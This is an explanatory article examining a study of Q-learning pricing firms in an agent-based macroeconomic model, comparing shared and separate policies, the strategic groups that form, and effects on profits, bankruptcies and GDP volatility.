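# Shared and separate policies among reinforcement-learning firms, and whether the firms split into strategic groups

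## Firms as learning agents, and what sharing a policy means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, judged only by a numerical reward. Economists use it to simulate firms that try out prices, observe the profit from each, and gradually favour the prices that earned high profits. A firm's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

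Twenty rival firms that learn to set prices in this way can train one shared policy or twenty separate ones. Sharing a policy speeds up learning by pooling the firms' experience, but the choice can also affect their prices and profits. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024) found that simulated firms with separate policies split into groups with different pricing behaviour and earned more on average than firms with a shared policy.

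### How a firm learns a price

At each step the firm observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*. In the model of Brusatin and colleagues, the state is how far the firm's price is above or below the market average and how far its production overshot or fell short of demand. The model rounds both numbers to a grid to keep the number of states finite. The action is a percentage change in the firm's price and another in its target output. The reward is the period's inflation-adjusted profit, or −100 if the firm has gone bankrupt.

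A firm that cared only about this period's profit would ignore how today's price affects its position tomorrow. Reinforcement learning therefore counts future rewards too, but *discounts* them, multiplying a reward *t* periods ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, the value in this model, a profit fourteen periods away counts for about half as much as the same profit now, and a steady profit of 1 per period for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists usually take γ to measure an agent's actual impatience, whereas computer scientists often choose it for convenience because it keeps infinite sums finite. The choice matters in a pricing model because the threat of low future profits can restrain a firm only if it gives those profits some weight.

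The firms learn by Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis and formalised with Peter Dayan in 1992. Each firm consults a *Q-table*, which has one entry for every combination of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each period the method revises a single entry:

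$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *s′* the next state, and α the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose a firm's price is 5% above the market average, and the firm has unsold goods and cuts its price. The entry for that action and state in its table is currently 40. The cut brings a profit of 6 and leads to a new state whose best entry is 50. With α = 0.1, the bracket comes to 6 + 0.95 × 50 = 53.5, and the new entry is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 53.5 = 41.35. If the firm had gone bankrupt instead, with the same next state, the entry would have dropped to 30.75. The calculation requires no demand curve or theory of how rivals behave, which is much of the method's appeal.

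A firm that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover a better one, so it has to *explore*. In this model, it acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. Training lasts 100 episodes of 5,000 periods each. In the first episode ε is 1, so every action is random. It is then multiplied by 0.9 after each episode until it reaches a floor of 0.01, at about the 45th episode.

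### One table or twenty

The two training arrangements differ in which table each firm reads and writes:

```
SHARED POLICY                      SEPARATE POLICIES

one table Q, all zeros             tables Q[1] ... Q[N], all zeros
every period:                      every period:
  for each firm i:                   for each firm i:
    observe state s[i]                 observe state s[i]
    a[i] = choose(Q, s[i])             a[i] = choose(Q[i], s[i])
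  run the market                     run the market
  for each firm i:                   for each firm i:
    observe reward, next state         observe reward, next state
    update Q at (s[i], a[i])           update Q[i] at (s[i], a[i])
```

`choose` is the exploration rule and `update` is the formula above. Computer scientists call the left-hand arrangement parameter sharing and the right-hand one independent learning.

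With twenty firms, a shared table receives twenty updates per period and a separate table receives one. Over all of training, that is ten million updates against half a million. The drawback of sharing a table is that every entry blends the experience of all the firms. If the same price cut in the same observed state pays well for one firm and badly for another, perhaps because one carries more debt and the state doesn't include debt, the shared entry ends up between the values for the two firms.

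Firms that share a table can still behave differently at the same time. A firm priced 10% above the market average and one priced 10% below it look up different rows, which may well contain different actions. Since the state includes the firm's own relative price, a table could even hold entries that keep high-priced firms expensive and low-priced firms cheap. But once exploration has stopped, firms with a shared table can't respond differently to the *same* observed state.

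An *agent identity input* removes that restriction. The programmer adds a label to each observation, so that "5% above average, goods unsold" becomes "firm 7, 5% above average, goods unsold". Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) call this agent indication, and prove in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that with such labels a single policy can represent any collection of separate ones. In a plain Q-table, the labels divide the table into twenty blocks and each firm reads and writes only its own, so the firms in effect have separate policies. But a neural network computes its values from one common set of parameters, so an update from one firm's experience still alters the values for all the others. The shared table of Brusatin and colleagues has no label.

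So it matters whether a claim about sharing concerns what a policy could represent or what it is likely to learn. *MD-BED* (2026), a paper on coordinating several designers of experiments, shows that without a label, shared policies can represent only a subset of what separate policies can, but may still do better in practice because they use limited data more efficiently. Names don't reliably show which arrangement a study used. For example, *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has "independent" in its title, but its agents share all their parameters and use a label to tell themselves apart.

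A *copied policy* is one that a single firm learns alone and the programmer then installs in many firms with no further training. These firms all follow the same rule, as they would with a shared policy, but the rule was learned under different conditions. Firms that share a policy during training face a market full of firms like themselves, and their common table adapts to that. A copied policy was never trained against copies of itself. For example, if a firm learns to undercut ninety-nine sluggish rivals and nineteen of them are then given its policy, the policy's estimates no longer fit the market.

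### Why economists put learners into simulated economies

These firms operate in an *agent-based model*. *Economic World Model* (2026) describes an approach in which the modeller specifies the agents, their rules of behaviour, their interactions and the institutions around them, then runs the simulation. The modeller does not solve for the prices at which all markets balance. Such models can include bankruptcies, shortages and differences between firms, which standard equilibrium models tend to assume away.

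The weak point is the firms' rules, which an economist has to write down and defend even though many others are plausible too. In the model that Brusatin and colleagues took as their base, a firm raises its price by a small random percentage if it sold everything while charging less than the market average. It lowers its price if goods went unsold while it charged the average or more. Otherwise, it keeps its price and adjusts output. These rules are plausible, but Evans, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add in *ADAGE* that fixed rules expose agent-based models to the Lucas critique. This is the economist Robert Lucas's objection that people change their behaviour when policy or their environment changes, so rules drawn from the old conditions mislead about the new ones.

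The modeller gives a learning firm an objective, usually profit, instead of a written rule, and the firm learns its behaviour through training. Brusatin and colleagues replace some of the rule-based firms in their model with learning firms, which they call "fully rational". The label is generous. Unlike the rule-based firms, the learners maximise an objective, but it is safer to describe them as persistent profit-seekers with limited information, because they see only two rounded numbers about a large economy and work from a table of estimates.

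### Equilibrium and the moving target

Game theory offers a benchmark for where such profit-seekers might end up. In a *Nash equilibrium* no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The equilibrium is *symmetric* if all agents play the same strategy and *asymmetric* if some play different ones. Take two firms that can each sell either cheaply in bulk or dearly in small amounts, with these profits for the firm in the row:

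| | Rival sells cheap | Rival sells dear |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm sells cheap** | 2 | 6 |
| **Firm sells dear** | 4 | 3 |

If both firms charge the low price, each earns 2 but could earn 4 by switching alone to the high price. If both charge the high price, each earns 3 but could earn 6 by switching alone to the low price. When one charges the low price and the other the high price, neither gains by switching, so this is an asymmetric equilibrium, with an average profit of 5. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each firm randomly chooses the low price with probability 0.6, but the firms then choose the same price so often that each earns only 3.6 on average.

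The example shows why the choice of training arrangement could affect profits. After training, two firms that read the same row of the same table will take the same action and earn 2 or 3 each. Two firms with their own tables can divide the roles, but it is much less clear whether they will, because each is learning about a market that the other keeps changing.

This is the *moving-target problem*. Q-learning is proven to converge on the correct values for a single learner that tries every action often enough, but the proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of each outcome. Suppose that one firm learns while its rival mostly charges a high price. The firm's estimated value for charging a low price rises towards 6. Then the rival, which is also learning, switches to a low price, and the same action now yields 2. Leaving future profits aside, with α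 = 0.1 the firm needs about seven more tries to halve the gap between its estimate and the new value. By then the rival may have changed its behaviour again, partly in response to the firm's own changes. Terry and colleagues note that learners who train separately lose the guarantee of convergence for this reason.

Firms that share a policy still face rivals whose behaviour shifts during training, because an update to the common table can change how all twenty firms behave at once. Unlike firms with separate policies, they all shift together, according to the same estimates.

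### Where profits above the competitive level come from

Learning firms that earn more than competition would seem to allow may have learned to collude, but there are at least two other explanations. The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if one firm changed its behaviour.

A firm may simply have *market power*, the ability to raise its price without losing all its customers. In the model of Brusatin and colleagues, consumers visit only a few randomly chosen firms each period and buy from the cheapest first. If they visit very few, a firm with a very high price still meets consumers with money left to spend, even if its rivals don't cooperate with it or learn at all.

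Firms may also profit by occupying different *niches*, as the low-price and high-price sellers do in the table above. Each does the best it can given what the other is doing, so neither needs a threat to stay there. Brusatin and colleagues give a similar explanation for the higher profits of their separately trained firms, and stress that the model is not zero-sum. One learning firm can gain without another losing, partly because the joint profit they compare covers only the learning firms, so some of the money can come from consumers or from the rule-based firms.

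*Collusion*, in the strict sense, requires punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) takes its standard from the theory of repeated games, in which colluding firms keep prices high and respond to any departure in a way that makes it unprofitable. The threat is credible because carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest. The usual test is to force one firm to cut its price and watch how the others respond. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), for example, the firm makes the most profitable cut available for one period and then returns to its learned policy. If the rivals' response makes the cut unprofitable overall, that is evidence of collusion. If the cut is still profitable, something other than punishment is keeping prices high.

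Many authors have used "collusion" more loosely. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (2026) describes an influential 2008 study in which Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak counted any joint profit above the one-shot Nash level as collusive, although most of their firms had no memory and so could not punish anyone. *Emergent Strategic Behaviour in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model with Reinforcement Learning* (Delli Gatti, Coletta and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 simulation, also uses "market power" loosely. It applies the term to the whole group of separately trained firms, whose advantage may come as much from niches as from any one firm's power over its customers.

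Some high prices fit none of these descriptions. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites work by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza in which firms that learn at the same time make correlated errors in their estimates, and these errors alone keep prices high. This behavior looks more like a failure of learning than a strategy.

### Settled policies and steady economies

"Stability" in this literature can also mean either that the agents' policies have stopped changing or that the economy's output fluctuates little and few firms go bankrupt. Brusatin and colleagues report that their learners converged fully within the 100 training episodes, yet in some configurations national output fluctuated more than it did without learners. Firms that have settled on undercutting, for example, can keep driving rule-based rivals into bankruptcy indefinitely. Conversely, firms might keep switching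 between two almost equally profitable prices while total output barely changes.

In the test episodes, each firm follows its learned policy without exploring, so any volatility comes from how the economy behaves under those policies, not from ongoing learning. But policies that have stopped changing need not form a Nash equilibrium. Checking for one would require holding nineteen firms' policies fixed, retraining the twentieth firm from scratch, and seeing whether it could earn more.

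## The direct comparison: shared and separate policies in a simulated economy

Brusatin and colleagues compared shared and separate policies in a simulated economy with 1,000 workers, 100 firms that make consumption goods, 20 firms that make machinery and one bank. Only the consumption-goods firms can learn. In each experiment, between one and 20 of them do, and the other 80 to 99 follow a fixed rule. A learner can therefore make money by doing well against other learners or by exploiting firms that can't learn a better response, and its profits are hard to interpret without knowing which.

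### The market and its rule-based firms

The economy comes from *Emergent Dynamics of a Macroeconomic Agent Based Model with Capital and Credit* (2014), by Tiziana Assenza, Domenico Delli Gatti and Jakob Grazzini. Workers receive wages, and a separate class of capitalists receives dividends. Both deposit their savings at the bank, which lends to firms. A consumption-goods firm needs labour and machinery in fixed proportions, so a firm with enough machines to make 100 units but only enough workers to make 80 makes 80. Unsold goods don't carry over to the next period.

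Each consumer sets a budget based on income and deposits. If the cheapest of the firms visited can't supply enough to use up the budget, the consumer moves on to the next cheapest. The number of firms each consumer visits, written z_c, controls how competitive the market is, and Brusatin and colleagues varied it from 2 to 10. On average, 20 of the 1,000 workers visit each firm when z_c is 2, and 50 when z_c is 5.

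A rule-based firm changes either its price or its output target, depending on what happened in the last period:

| | Price below the market average | Price at or above the average |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand matched or exceeded output** | Raise the price | Keep the price, raise the output target |
| **Goods went unsold** | Keep the price, lower the output target | Cut the price |

The price change is random, 5% on average and never more than 10%. The output change closes 90% of the gap between production and demand. For example, a firm with a low price that made 100 units and sold only 80 lowers its production target to 82.

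This rule leaves the firms open to undercutting. A firm priced below the average responds to unsold goods by producing less, never by cutting its price further. Firms priced above the average do cut their prices, but a learner can cut faster, by up to 26% in a single period.

### What the learners can see and do

The model takes the logarithm of each of the learners' two observations (the ratio of price to market average and the ratio of output to demand) and rounds it to the nearest of 11 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2. This grid is coarse. Its middle value covers every price from 18% below the market average to 22% above it, so a firm priced 10% above the average and one priced 10% below it look up the same row of the table. All prices above about six times the average also count as a single state.

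The learners have finer control over their actions. They choose among 11 price changes, from a 26% cut to a 35% rise, with a smallest step of about 6%. They choose changes in target output from the same 11 options. With 121 states and 121 combinations of actions, a Q-table has 14,641 entries.

The reward is profit, defined as revenue minus labour, investment, debt instalments and dividends. Companies normally pay dividends out of profit, so "profit" in this study is closer to the cash a firm keeps.

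Each episode runs for 300 periods before the learners take over their firms. After the 100 training episodes, Brusatin and colleagues ran 20 test episodes and averaged the results. They describe only one round of training for each setting, so their error bars show how much the results vary when the same trained firms meet different random events. Because the groups form during learning, a reader would want to know how much the results would vary if the firms learned again from scratch, which the error bars don't show.

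### One learner among 99 rule-based firms

With a single learner, the result depended sharply on z_c. When consumers compared only two firms (z_c = 2), the learner produced very little and charged extremely high prices, which Brusatin and colleagues call the market-power strategy. At z_c = 5, it instead undercut its rivals and sold large quantities, which they call dumping. The change between strategies came at a z_c of about 3, a value they assign to both in their text.

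In sample runs with z_c = 5, the learner kept its price just below that of a rule-based firm and sold far more throughout. The rule-based firm's sales sometimes dropped to zero, a sign of bankruptcy, and recovered slowly. The learner avoided bankruptcy under both strategies.

Much of this follows from how consumers shop. They have a sum of money to spend rather than a list of goods to buy, and the market as described has no price at which they refuse to buy. Suppose a consumer has 10 left after visiting cheaper firms. A firm charging 1 must make ten units to collect that money, while a firm charging 5 must make only two. If each unit costs 0.8 to make, the first firm earns a profit of 2 and the second earns 8.4. A firm that depends on these leftover budgets therefore gains from every price rise. Real shoppers would stop buying at some price, so the extreme prices may be an artefact of how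 the model represents consumers.

The strategy fails when too few shoppers still have money by the time they reach the most expensive firm. Suppose each cheaper firm runs out of stock after serving half of its visitors. With z_c = 2, the most expensive firm receives 20 workers, of whom 10 still have money. With z_c = 5, it receives 50, but they have all visited four cheaper firms first and only about 3 have money left. The cheapest firm is the first stop for all 20 or all 50 of its visitors. The share left unserved is invented for this example, but for any share below one half, wider search takes customers from the expensive firm and brings more to the cheap one, which fits the switch from market power to dumping.

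### More learners, with one table or many

Brusatin and colleagues then fixed z_c at 5 and increased the number of learners, first with a shared policy and then with separate ones. The table below lists their results alongside a measure of how crowded the market is, which is the chance that a consumer who visits one learner also visits at least one other in the same period. This chance follows from the shopping rule, assuming that consumers pick five different firms and are equally likely to pick any firm.

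| Learners | Chance of also visiting another learner | Shared policy | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Dumping | Dumping |
| 2 | 4% | Dumping | Dumping |
| 3 | 8% | Price-taking | All three dump |
| 4 | 12% | Price-taking | Dumping and price-taking |
| 15 | 46% | Price-taking | Dumping, price-taking and market power |
| 20 | 58% | Price-taking | Dumping, price-taking and market power |

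Price-taking means selling moderate amounts at about the market price. Brusatin and colleagues call it "perfect competition", though they admit this stretches the technical term. In a sample run with five learners, a learner typically sold fewer goods than a rule-based firm, at a similar or lower price.

With a shared policy, the learners' average profit fell abruptly when their number rose from two to three, then declined gradually as more joined. It stayed above the profit of the rule-based firms, but the only evidence for this is a single run, and the paper doesn't otherwise report what rule-based firms earned.

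The paper's explanation for the abrupt fall is that three or more profit-seeking firms compete so fiercely that price-taking becomes the only viable strategy. This is hard to reconcile with the middle column of figures. Going from two learners to three raises the chance that a customer sees a second learner from 4% to 8%, a small change in direct rivalry. The learners also affect one another indirectly, through the average price, the labour market and the bankruptcies they cause, and these effects might be larger. But the experiment with separate policies gives a stronger reason for doubt, because three separately trained firms went on dumping and earned "drastically higher profits" than three firms with a shared policy. So three firms could still profit from dumping in this market, but the firms with a shared policy either did not learn to do so or could not keep doing it.

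Across the rest of the range, firms with separate policies also earned more on average than firms with a shared one, but the economy was more volatile. Brusatin and colleagues plot these profits without printing the numbers, so their text supports a claim about which firms earned more but not a precise estimate of the difference.

With four learners, some firms dumped and others took the market price. By fifteen learners, a few had also adopted the market-power strategy. With twenty learners, a plot of each firm's median price against its median sales showed clusters that matched the three strategies.

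### Do niches explain the higher profits?

According to Brusatin and colleagues, the firms earn more with separate policies because they occupy different market niches. Dumping pays well for a few firms but would be unsustainable if all the learners did it at once. Separate policies let a few firms dump while the others do something else.

This is plausible for fifteen or twenty learners. With that many, about half of a learner's customers also see another learner, and one more dumping firm would take many of its sales from the existing dumping firms. A firm might then do better by charging the market price, or by charging a very high price and facing no competition for the money customers have left.

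With three learners, though, niches in this sense can't explain the difference in profit. All three firms dump, so there are no strategic groups, yet separate policies already earn far more than the shared policy. Whatever causes that gap could also contribute to the gap with twenty learners, where the presence of groups may make the niche explanation seem more plausible than it is.

The case of four learners is ambiguous. Dumping may have become crowded, leading one or more firms to find a better alternative. But only 12% of customers saw a second learner, so some firms may instead have failed to learn to dump and settled for a less profitable strategy.

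Average profits can't show which explanation is right, because the two differ in how much each firm earns. The authors conclude that segregation increased "profits for all", but their evidence concerns the average. Suppose that twenty firms with a shared policy earn 2 each, and that with separate policies five firms dump and earn 8 while fifteen take the market price and still earn 2. The average rises from 2 to 3.5, even though three quarters of the firms gain nothing. A price-taking firm that switched to dumping should gain nothing if the groups are niches in the full sense, meaning that no firm would want to move, but it should gain a lot if the price-taking firms are poor learners.

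A direct way to test whether the firms are in equilibrium is to freeze nineteen trained firms and retrain the twentieth from scratch, ideally several times. Brusatin and colleagues judged it infeasible to compute their model's equilibrium because of the model's size and the number of possible strategies. Retraining one firm takes much less computation, and is like their one-learner experiment with nineteen more firms following fixed policies. If the retrained firm earned much more than before, that would show that the firms are not in equilibrium. A failure to earn more would not prove that they are, since Q-learning might miss a profitable change.

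Other researchers have run similar checks in smaller models. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the Q-table, to compute and verify equilibria in markets with a few large firms and a fixed end date. It focuses on a 1965 model by the economist Reinhard Selten. The equilibria can be derived analytically when no firm can drop out, but not when losses can drive firms from the market and predatory pricing becomes possible. The dumping strategy belongs to this harder case because it drives rule-based firms into bankruptcy.

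### Who pays for the extra profit

According to the paper, the game is not zero-sum, which explains how all the learners could gain at once. That doesn't show whether separate policies create value or just move money from other parts of the economy to the learners.

The paper's description of dumping suggests that much of the learners' profit from it is a transfer from rule-based firms. It says that firms with exploitative strategies take advantage of rule-based firms and make them more susceptible to bankruptcy. There are 80 rule-based firms when twenty firms learn, and 97 when three do. If a few separately trained firms take sales from this majority while the shared-policy firms do not, the learners' average profit rises without any benefit to firms as a whole.

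Consumers could also be worse off, depending on the firm's strategy. A dumping firm's customers get low prices, at least while the rule-based competitors survive, but a market-power firm's customers get very little for their money.

An experiment could separate these effects by reporting the rule-based firms' profits and the quantity of goods households receive under both training arrangements. Raising the number of learners from 20 towards 100 would also help. If the advantage of separate policies disappears as learners replace the rule-based firms, it came from exploiting those firms. An advantage that survives with 100 learners would make the niche account much more credible.

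The advantage may also depend on the rule those firms follow. In *Implications of Behavioral Rules in Agent-Based Macroeconomics*, Herbert Dawid, Delli Gatti and colleagues put four versions of firms' price and quantity rules into one calibrated model. The four versions behaved very similarly in normal times, but responded quite differently to shocks to demand, costs and productivity. For a rule-based firm, a rival that suddenly starts to dump is a shock to demand, so learners might not find the same opportunities, or form the same groups, against firms with a different rule. A rule that let cheap firms keep cutting their prices would be the obvious one to try.

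### Differences in the amount and kind of learning

The shared table also gets twenty times as many updates as a separate one. That should help the shared policy, but it earned less, so a simple shortage of data can't explain the result. The difference in updates could still matter, because better-informed firms may compete harder and poorly informed firms may end up with high joint profits by accident.

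The separate tables are thinly trained. Under the exploration schedule, each firm takes about 52,000 random actions over the whole of training. That averages between three and four tries for each of a table's 14,641 entries, compared with about 71 when twenty firms share a table. All entries start at zero, and with a learning rate of 0.1, that starting value still has a weight of 66% after four updates. A firm's estimates will be much better for its usual states than for the rest, but a separately trained firm may have only rough estimates of what most of its alternatives are worth.

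Groups could form for this reason alone. One firm might do well early with low prices and keep using them, while another does tolerably well near the market price and never tries undercutting for long enough to see its value. Rawat warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting values, and that they can converge to inferior policies without any sign of it. Brusatin and colleagues plot a sample learning curve in which learners come to earn more than rule-based firms during training, but a firm stuck on a mediocre strategy could produce a similar curve.

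The learning rate also has a different effect in each arrangement. If twenty firms in the same state take the same action, they update one entry of the shared table twenty times in a single period. That entry keeps only 12% of its previous value, whereas an entry in a separate table keeps 90% after its one update. The shared table can therefore adjust quickly to the latest market conditions, while separate tables average over a longer stretch of experience. This might contribute to the sudden loss of dumping at three learners, though the effect is milder there because three updates leave 73% of the old value.

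Experimenters could remove most of these differences quite easily. They could update the shared table with the experience of one randomly chosen firm per period, which would equalise the number of updates and the speed of forgetting. They could also train the separate firms for twenty times as long and slow the decline in exploration to match. If the groups come from too little training, longer training should blur them, and their sizes should vary considerably between runs with different random seeds. If the groups are real niches, they should survive longer training, and roughly the same number of firms should end up in each one in every run.

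A more basic problem is that Brusatin and colleagues identified the groups by looking at plots. The clusters among twenty learners may well be obvious, but with four learners a "group" can be a single firm. A median can also hide a firm that alternates between two strategies. Applying a standard clustering measure to the firms' behaviour over time, and comparing the results across many training runs, would show how many groups there are and how distinct they are.

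### Being different or learning alone

Separate policies allow firms to behave differently in the same observed state, but they also stop firms from learning from one another's experience. Brusatin and colleagues did not try a shared policy with an agent identity input, which would let firms behave differently while still learning from shared experience. In a plain Q-table, a unique label for every firm would recreate the separate tables, so testing this would require a neural network or fewer labels than firms.

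One could, for instance, randomly give each of the twenty firms one of three labels and keep a single table with a block for each label. Firms with the same label would pool their experience, and each block could settle on its own strategy. If the firms earned about as much as they do with twenty separate tables, the ability to differ would be enough to explain the higher profits. If they earned no more than they do with the fully shared table, the higher profits would more likely come from each firm learning only from its own experience.

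An experimenter could run a similar test after training by taking one trained table from each strategic group and copying it to every firm in that group. If average profits hold up, three policies are enough, and the differences between groups account for the profits. If profits collapse, they must depend on differences among firms in the same group that a plot of median prices and sales doesn't show.

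A shared table can contain entries that keep a high-priced firm's prices high, so it might sustain a market-power group even without labels. The shared-policy firms in the experiment never ended up with such a group. Starting them at widely different prices would show whether a shared table can maintain a split that it doesn't produce from a uniform start.

### The claim of tacit coordination

Brusatin and colleagues use the phrase "subtle tacit coordination" to explain how three separately trained firms could all keep dumping. Tacit coordination normally means that firms adjust to one another without communicating, and readers who know the literature on pricing algorithms may take it to imply collusion. The authors did not test for such coordination by forcing one firm to depart from its policy and watching how the other two responded.

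The design makes it unlikely that learners will punish a rival's price cut. Each learner observes its own sales and its own price relative to the average, but not any rival's price. If one of the three learners among the 100 firms cut its price by 26%, the most allowed in one period, a simple average of all prices would move by about 0.25%, while neighbouring values on the learners' grid are almost 50% apart. The other two learners might notice lost sales, but only about 8% of their customers also visit another learner, and their measure of demand is just as coarse. They would therefore rarely detect the cut, and they could not tell which firm had made it.

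A simpler explanation is that each of the three firms dumps because dumping works against the 97 rule-based firms, and that the three hardly interact. Copying one firm's table into all three would test this. If the three identical firms earn as much as the original three, coordination isn't needed to explain the result, and the remaining question is why the shared policy didn't learn to dump. If the identical firms do badly, the small differences among the original policies matter. It would then be worth forcing one firm to change its price to see whether the others respond.

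### The 2026 follow-up

In a working paper for CESifo, a research network based in Munich, Delli Gatti and colleagues again replaced some of the rule-based firms in a macroeconomic agent-based model with firms that learn to maximise profit. With a shared policy, the learners converged to a regime of market power, predatory pricing or "quasi-perfect competition", depending on how competitive the market was and what share of the firms were learners. With separate policies, the learners split into different strategies without explicit coordination. They achieved more market power in aggregate and a higher producer surplus, which is the amount by which firms' revenue exceeds the least they would accept for their goods.

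The qualitative pattern is therefore the same as in 2024. The term "predatory pricing" replaces "dumping", but in competition law it usually means pricing below cost to drive out rivals, then raising prices to recover the losses. The dumping firm of 2024 was highly profitable while its prices were low, so it had no losses to recover. The measure of profit may be more informative than before. If producer surplus covers every consumption-goods firm, a higher figure under separate policies means that the learners gained more than the rule-based firms lost. If it covers only the learners, their higher profit could still be a transfer from the rule-based firms, as in 2024.

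The main addition is a stylised theory, a deliberately simplified mathematical model that links how intensely learning and rule-based firms compete to the pricing strategy that is optimal for the learners. This is a sensible place to look for an explanation, since the results already show the best strategy changing with z_c when there is only one learner. A theory of this link can explain why a market favours one strategy over another. To explain segregation, it would also have to show why identical learners in the same market should choose different strategies, which depends on how the payoff from each strategy changes as more learners adopt it.

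The follow-up is only weak evidence that an unrelated team would get the same result. Three of its six authors, Delli Gatti, Andrea Coletta and Aldo Glielmo, also wrote the 2024 paper, and Delli Gatti co-authored the 2014 economy on which that paper was built. The follow-up cites the published version of that economy, and the bibliographic database IDEAS lists the 2024 paper first among the works most closely related to the follow-up by citations. Three new co-authors and a theoretical model add scrutiny. But researchers who extend their own work tend to keep their earlier modelling choices, such as the shopping rule, the coarse grid or the length of training, and any of these might have produced the strategic groups. A replication by an unrelated team, with its own code and a different base economy, would be much more convincing.

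## Output, bankruptcies and volatility when learning firms spread

Learning firms share workers and customers with the rest of the economy, so their pricing also affects firms and households that don't learn. To measure the overall effect, Brusatin and colleagues recorded gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, over the last 1,000 periods of each simulation. They compared its average (a measure of prosperity) and standard deviation (a measure of instability) with those of the same economy without learners. Each consumer visited five firms (z_c = 5) in all of these runs.

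### Output was higher with any number of learners

Average GDP was above the baseline for every number of learners tested, whether they shared a policy or had separate ones. It was highest when 7, 10 or 15 learners, all price-taking firms, shared a policy.

The results support the claim that some learners are better than none for total output. They do not support the abstract's stronger claim that a higher number of learners always improves it. If output peaked at between 7 and 15 learners, going to 20 did not raise it further, at least with a shared policy.

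Brusatin and colleagues find the rise unsurprising because profit-seeking firms have a greater incentive to produce, but profit can also be a reason to produce less. When consumers visited only two firms, the paper's lone learner made very little and charged extremely high prices. The GDP comparison covers only z_c = 5, so it doesn't measure output in markets where that strategy is profitable.

Even at z_c = 5, the explanation doesn't fit price-taking learners very well. In the sample run with five learners, a learner typically sold fewer goods than a rule-based firm. Replacing rule-based firms with learners that sell less should lower output unless something else changes.

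Learning firms may raise output by being more reliable. Suppose a rule-based firm sells 100 units per period when solvent, but spends a quarter of its time bankrupt and selling nothing. It averages 75 units, so replacing it with a learner that sells 85 every period adds 10. Five such learners would add 50 units to an economy making about 7,500, or 0.7%. If GDP rose by much more than this, most of the increase must have come from the other 95 firms, perhaps because fewer of them failed.

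Lower prices are another possible explanation, and a more natural one for dumping. Consumers in this model set a budget in money, so a consumer with 10 to spend buys 10 units at a price of 1 and 12.5 units at a price of 0.8. As long as firms can find the workers and machines to make the extra goods, a price cut raises real output directly. Splitting GDP into the output of learning and rule-based firms would show which explanation is right.

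### Volatility changed with the learners' strategy

Under a shared policy, one or two learners followed a dumping strategy, and GDP was more volatile than in the baseline. With three learners, the policy switched to price-taking and volatility fell below the baseline, where it stayed as more learners joined.

Separate policies consistently produced more volatility than a shared policy. Volatility fell only gradually as the number of learners grew. Brusatin and colleagues attribute this to price-taking slowly becoming the most common strategy among the separately trained firms.

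Part of the fall could also come from having fewer fragile firms. Each learner had been trained to avoid bankruptcy and replaced a rule-based firm that had not. Going from one learner to twenty cuts the number of rule-based firms from 99 to 80, which might make the economy more stable whatever strategy the learners use. This can't explain the sudden drop with a shared policy, because going from two learners to three removes only one rule-based firm.

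A standard deviation measured in units of output also tends to grow with the economy. If average GDP rises from 100 to 110 and its standard deviation from 2 to 2.2, the standard deviation is still 2% of GDP. Some of the extra volatility from dumping may reflect this effect, because output was also above the baseline. But with 7, 10 or 15 learners, separate policies gave lower output and a higher standard deviation than a shared policy, so the economy with separate policies was more volatile in percentage terms too.

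### The proposed link from dumping to volatile output

According to Brusatin and colleagues, dumping firms exploit rule-based rivals and make them more susceptible to bankruptcy, which destabilises the economy. Their evidence for each step varies considerably:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Learners undercut rule-based firms and outsell them | Learners' average prices and sales over 20 test runs, plus a sample comparison with one rule-based firm |
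| Rule-based firms go bankrupt more often | A sample run in which one firm's sales sometimes fall to zero |
| The bankruptcies make GDP fluctuate more | GDP fluctuates more when learners dump, but there is no count of bankruptcies to compare it with |

In the sample run, rule-based firms fail while a learner is dumping, but showing that the dumping causes these failures would require a bankruptcy rate from runs without learners for comparison.

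The best evidence for the whole chain is that, with a shared policy, strategy and volatility change together when the number of learners rises from two to three. The learners stop dumping and volatility falls below the baseline, even though the makeup of the economy barely changes. That would be hard to explain if dumping had nothing to do with volatility.

But dumping could destabilise GDP without bankrupting anyone, by making one firm very large. If 100 equal firms each have independent output swings of 10%, the swings mostly cancel out and total output varies by about 1%. If one firm instead makes 20% of all output and the other 99 share the rest equally, the same 10% swings make total output vary by about 2.2%. Learners can also change their output targets by up to 35% in one period, so a dominant learner's own adjustments could noticeably destabilise the economy.

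A simple experiment could separate the two mechanisms by keeping the trained dumping firms but giving any rule-based firm that was about to fail enough money to continue. If volatility fell back to the baseline, bankruptcies were the cause. If it stayed high, the size of the dumping firms would be a better explanation.

### The response to a burst of spending

Brusatin and colleagues also tested how the economy responds to a sudden change in demand. They raised every household's propensity to consume, the tendency to spend rather than save, by 30% at a single moment, and compared the economy without learners to economies with seven learners under each training arrangement.

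Consumption returned to its previous level faster with learners, and prices rose less. Both effects were strongest with a shared policy. The paper interprets the quick return as a sign that firms met the extra demand sooner, and suggests that price-taking may be the reason. Consumption could also have fallen back quickly because households had run down their savings, but the lower inflation makes the paper's explanation more plausible.

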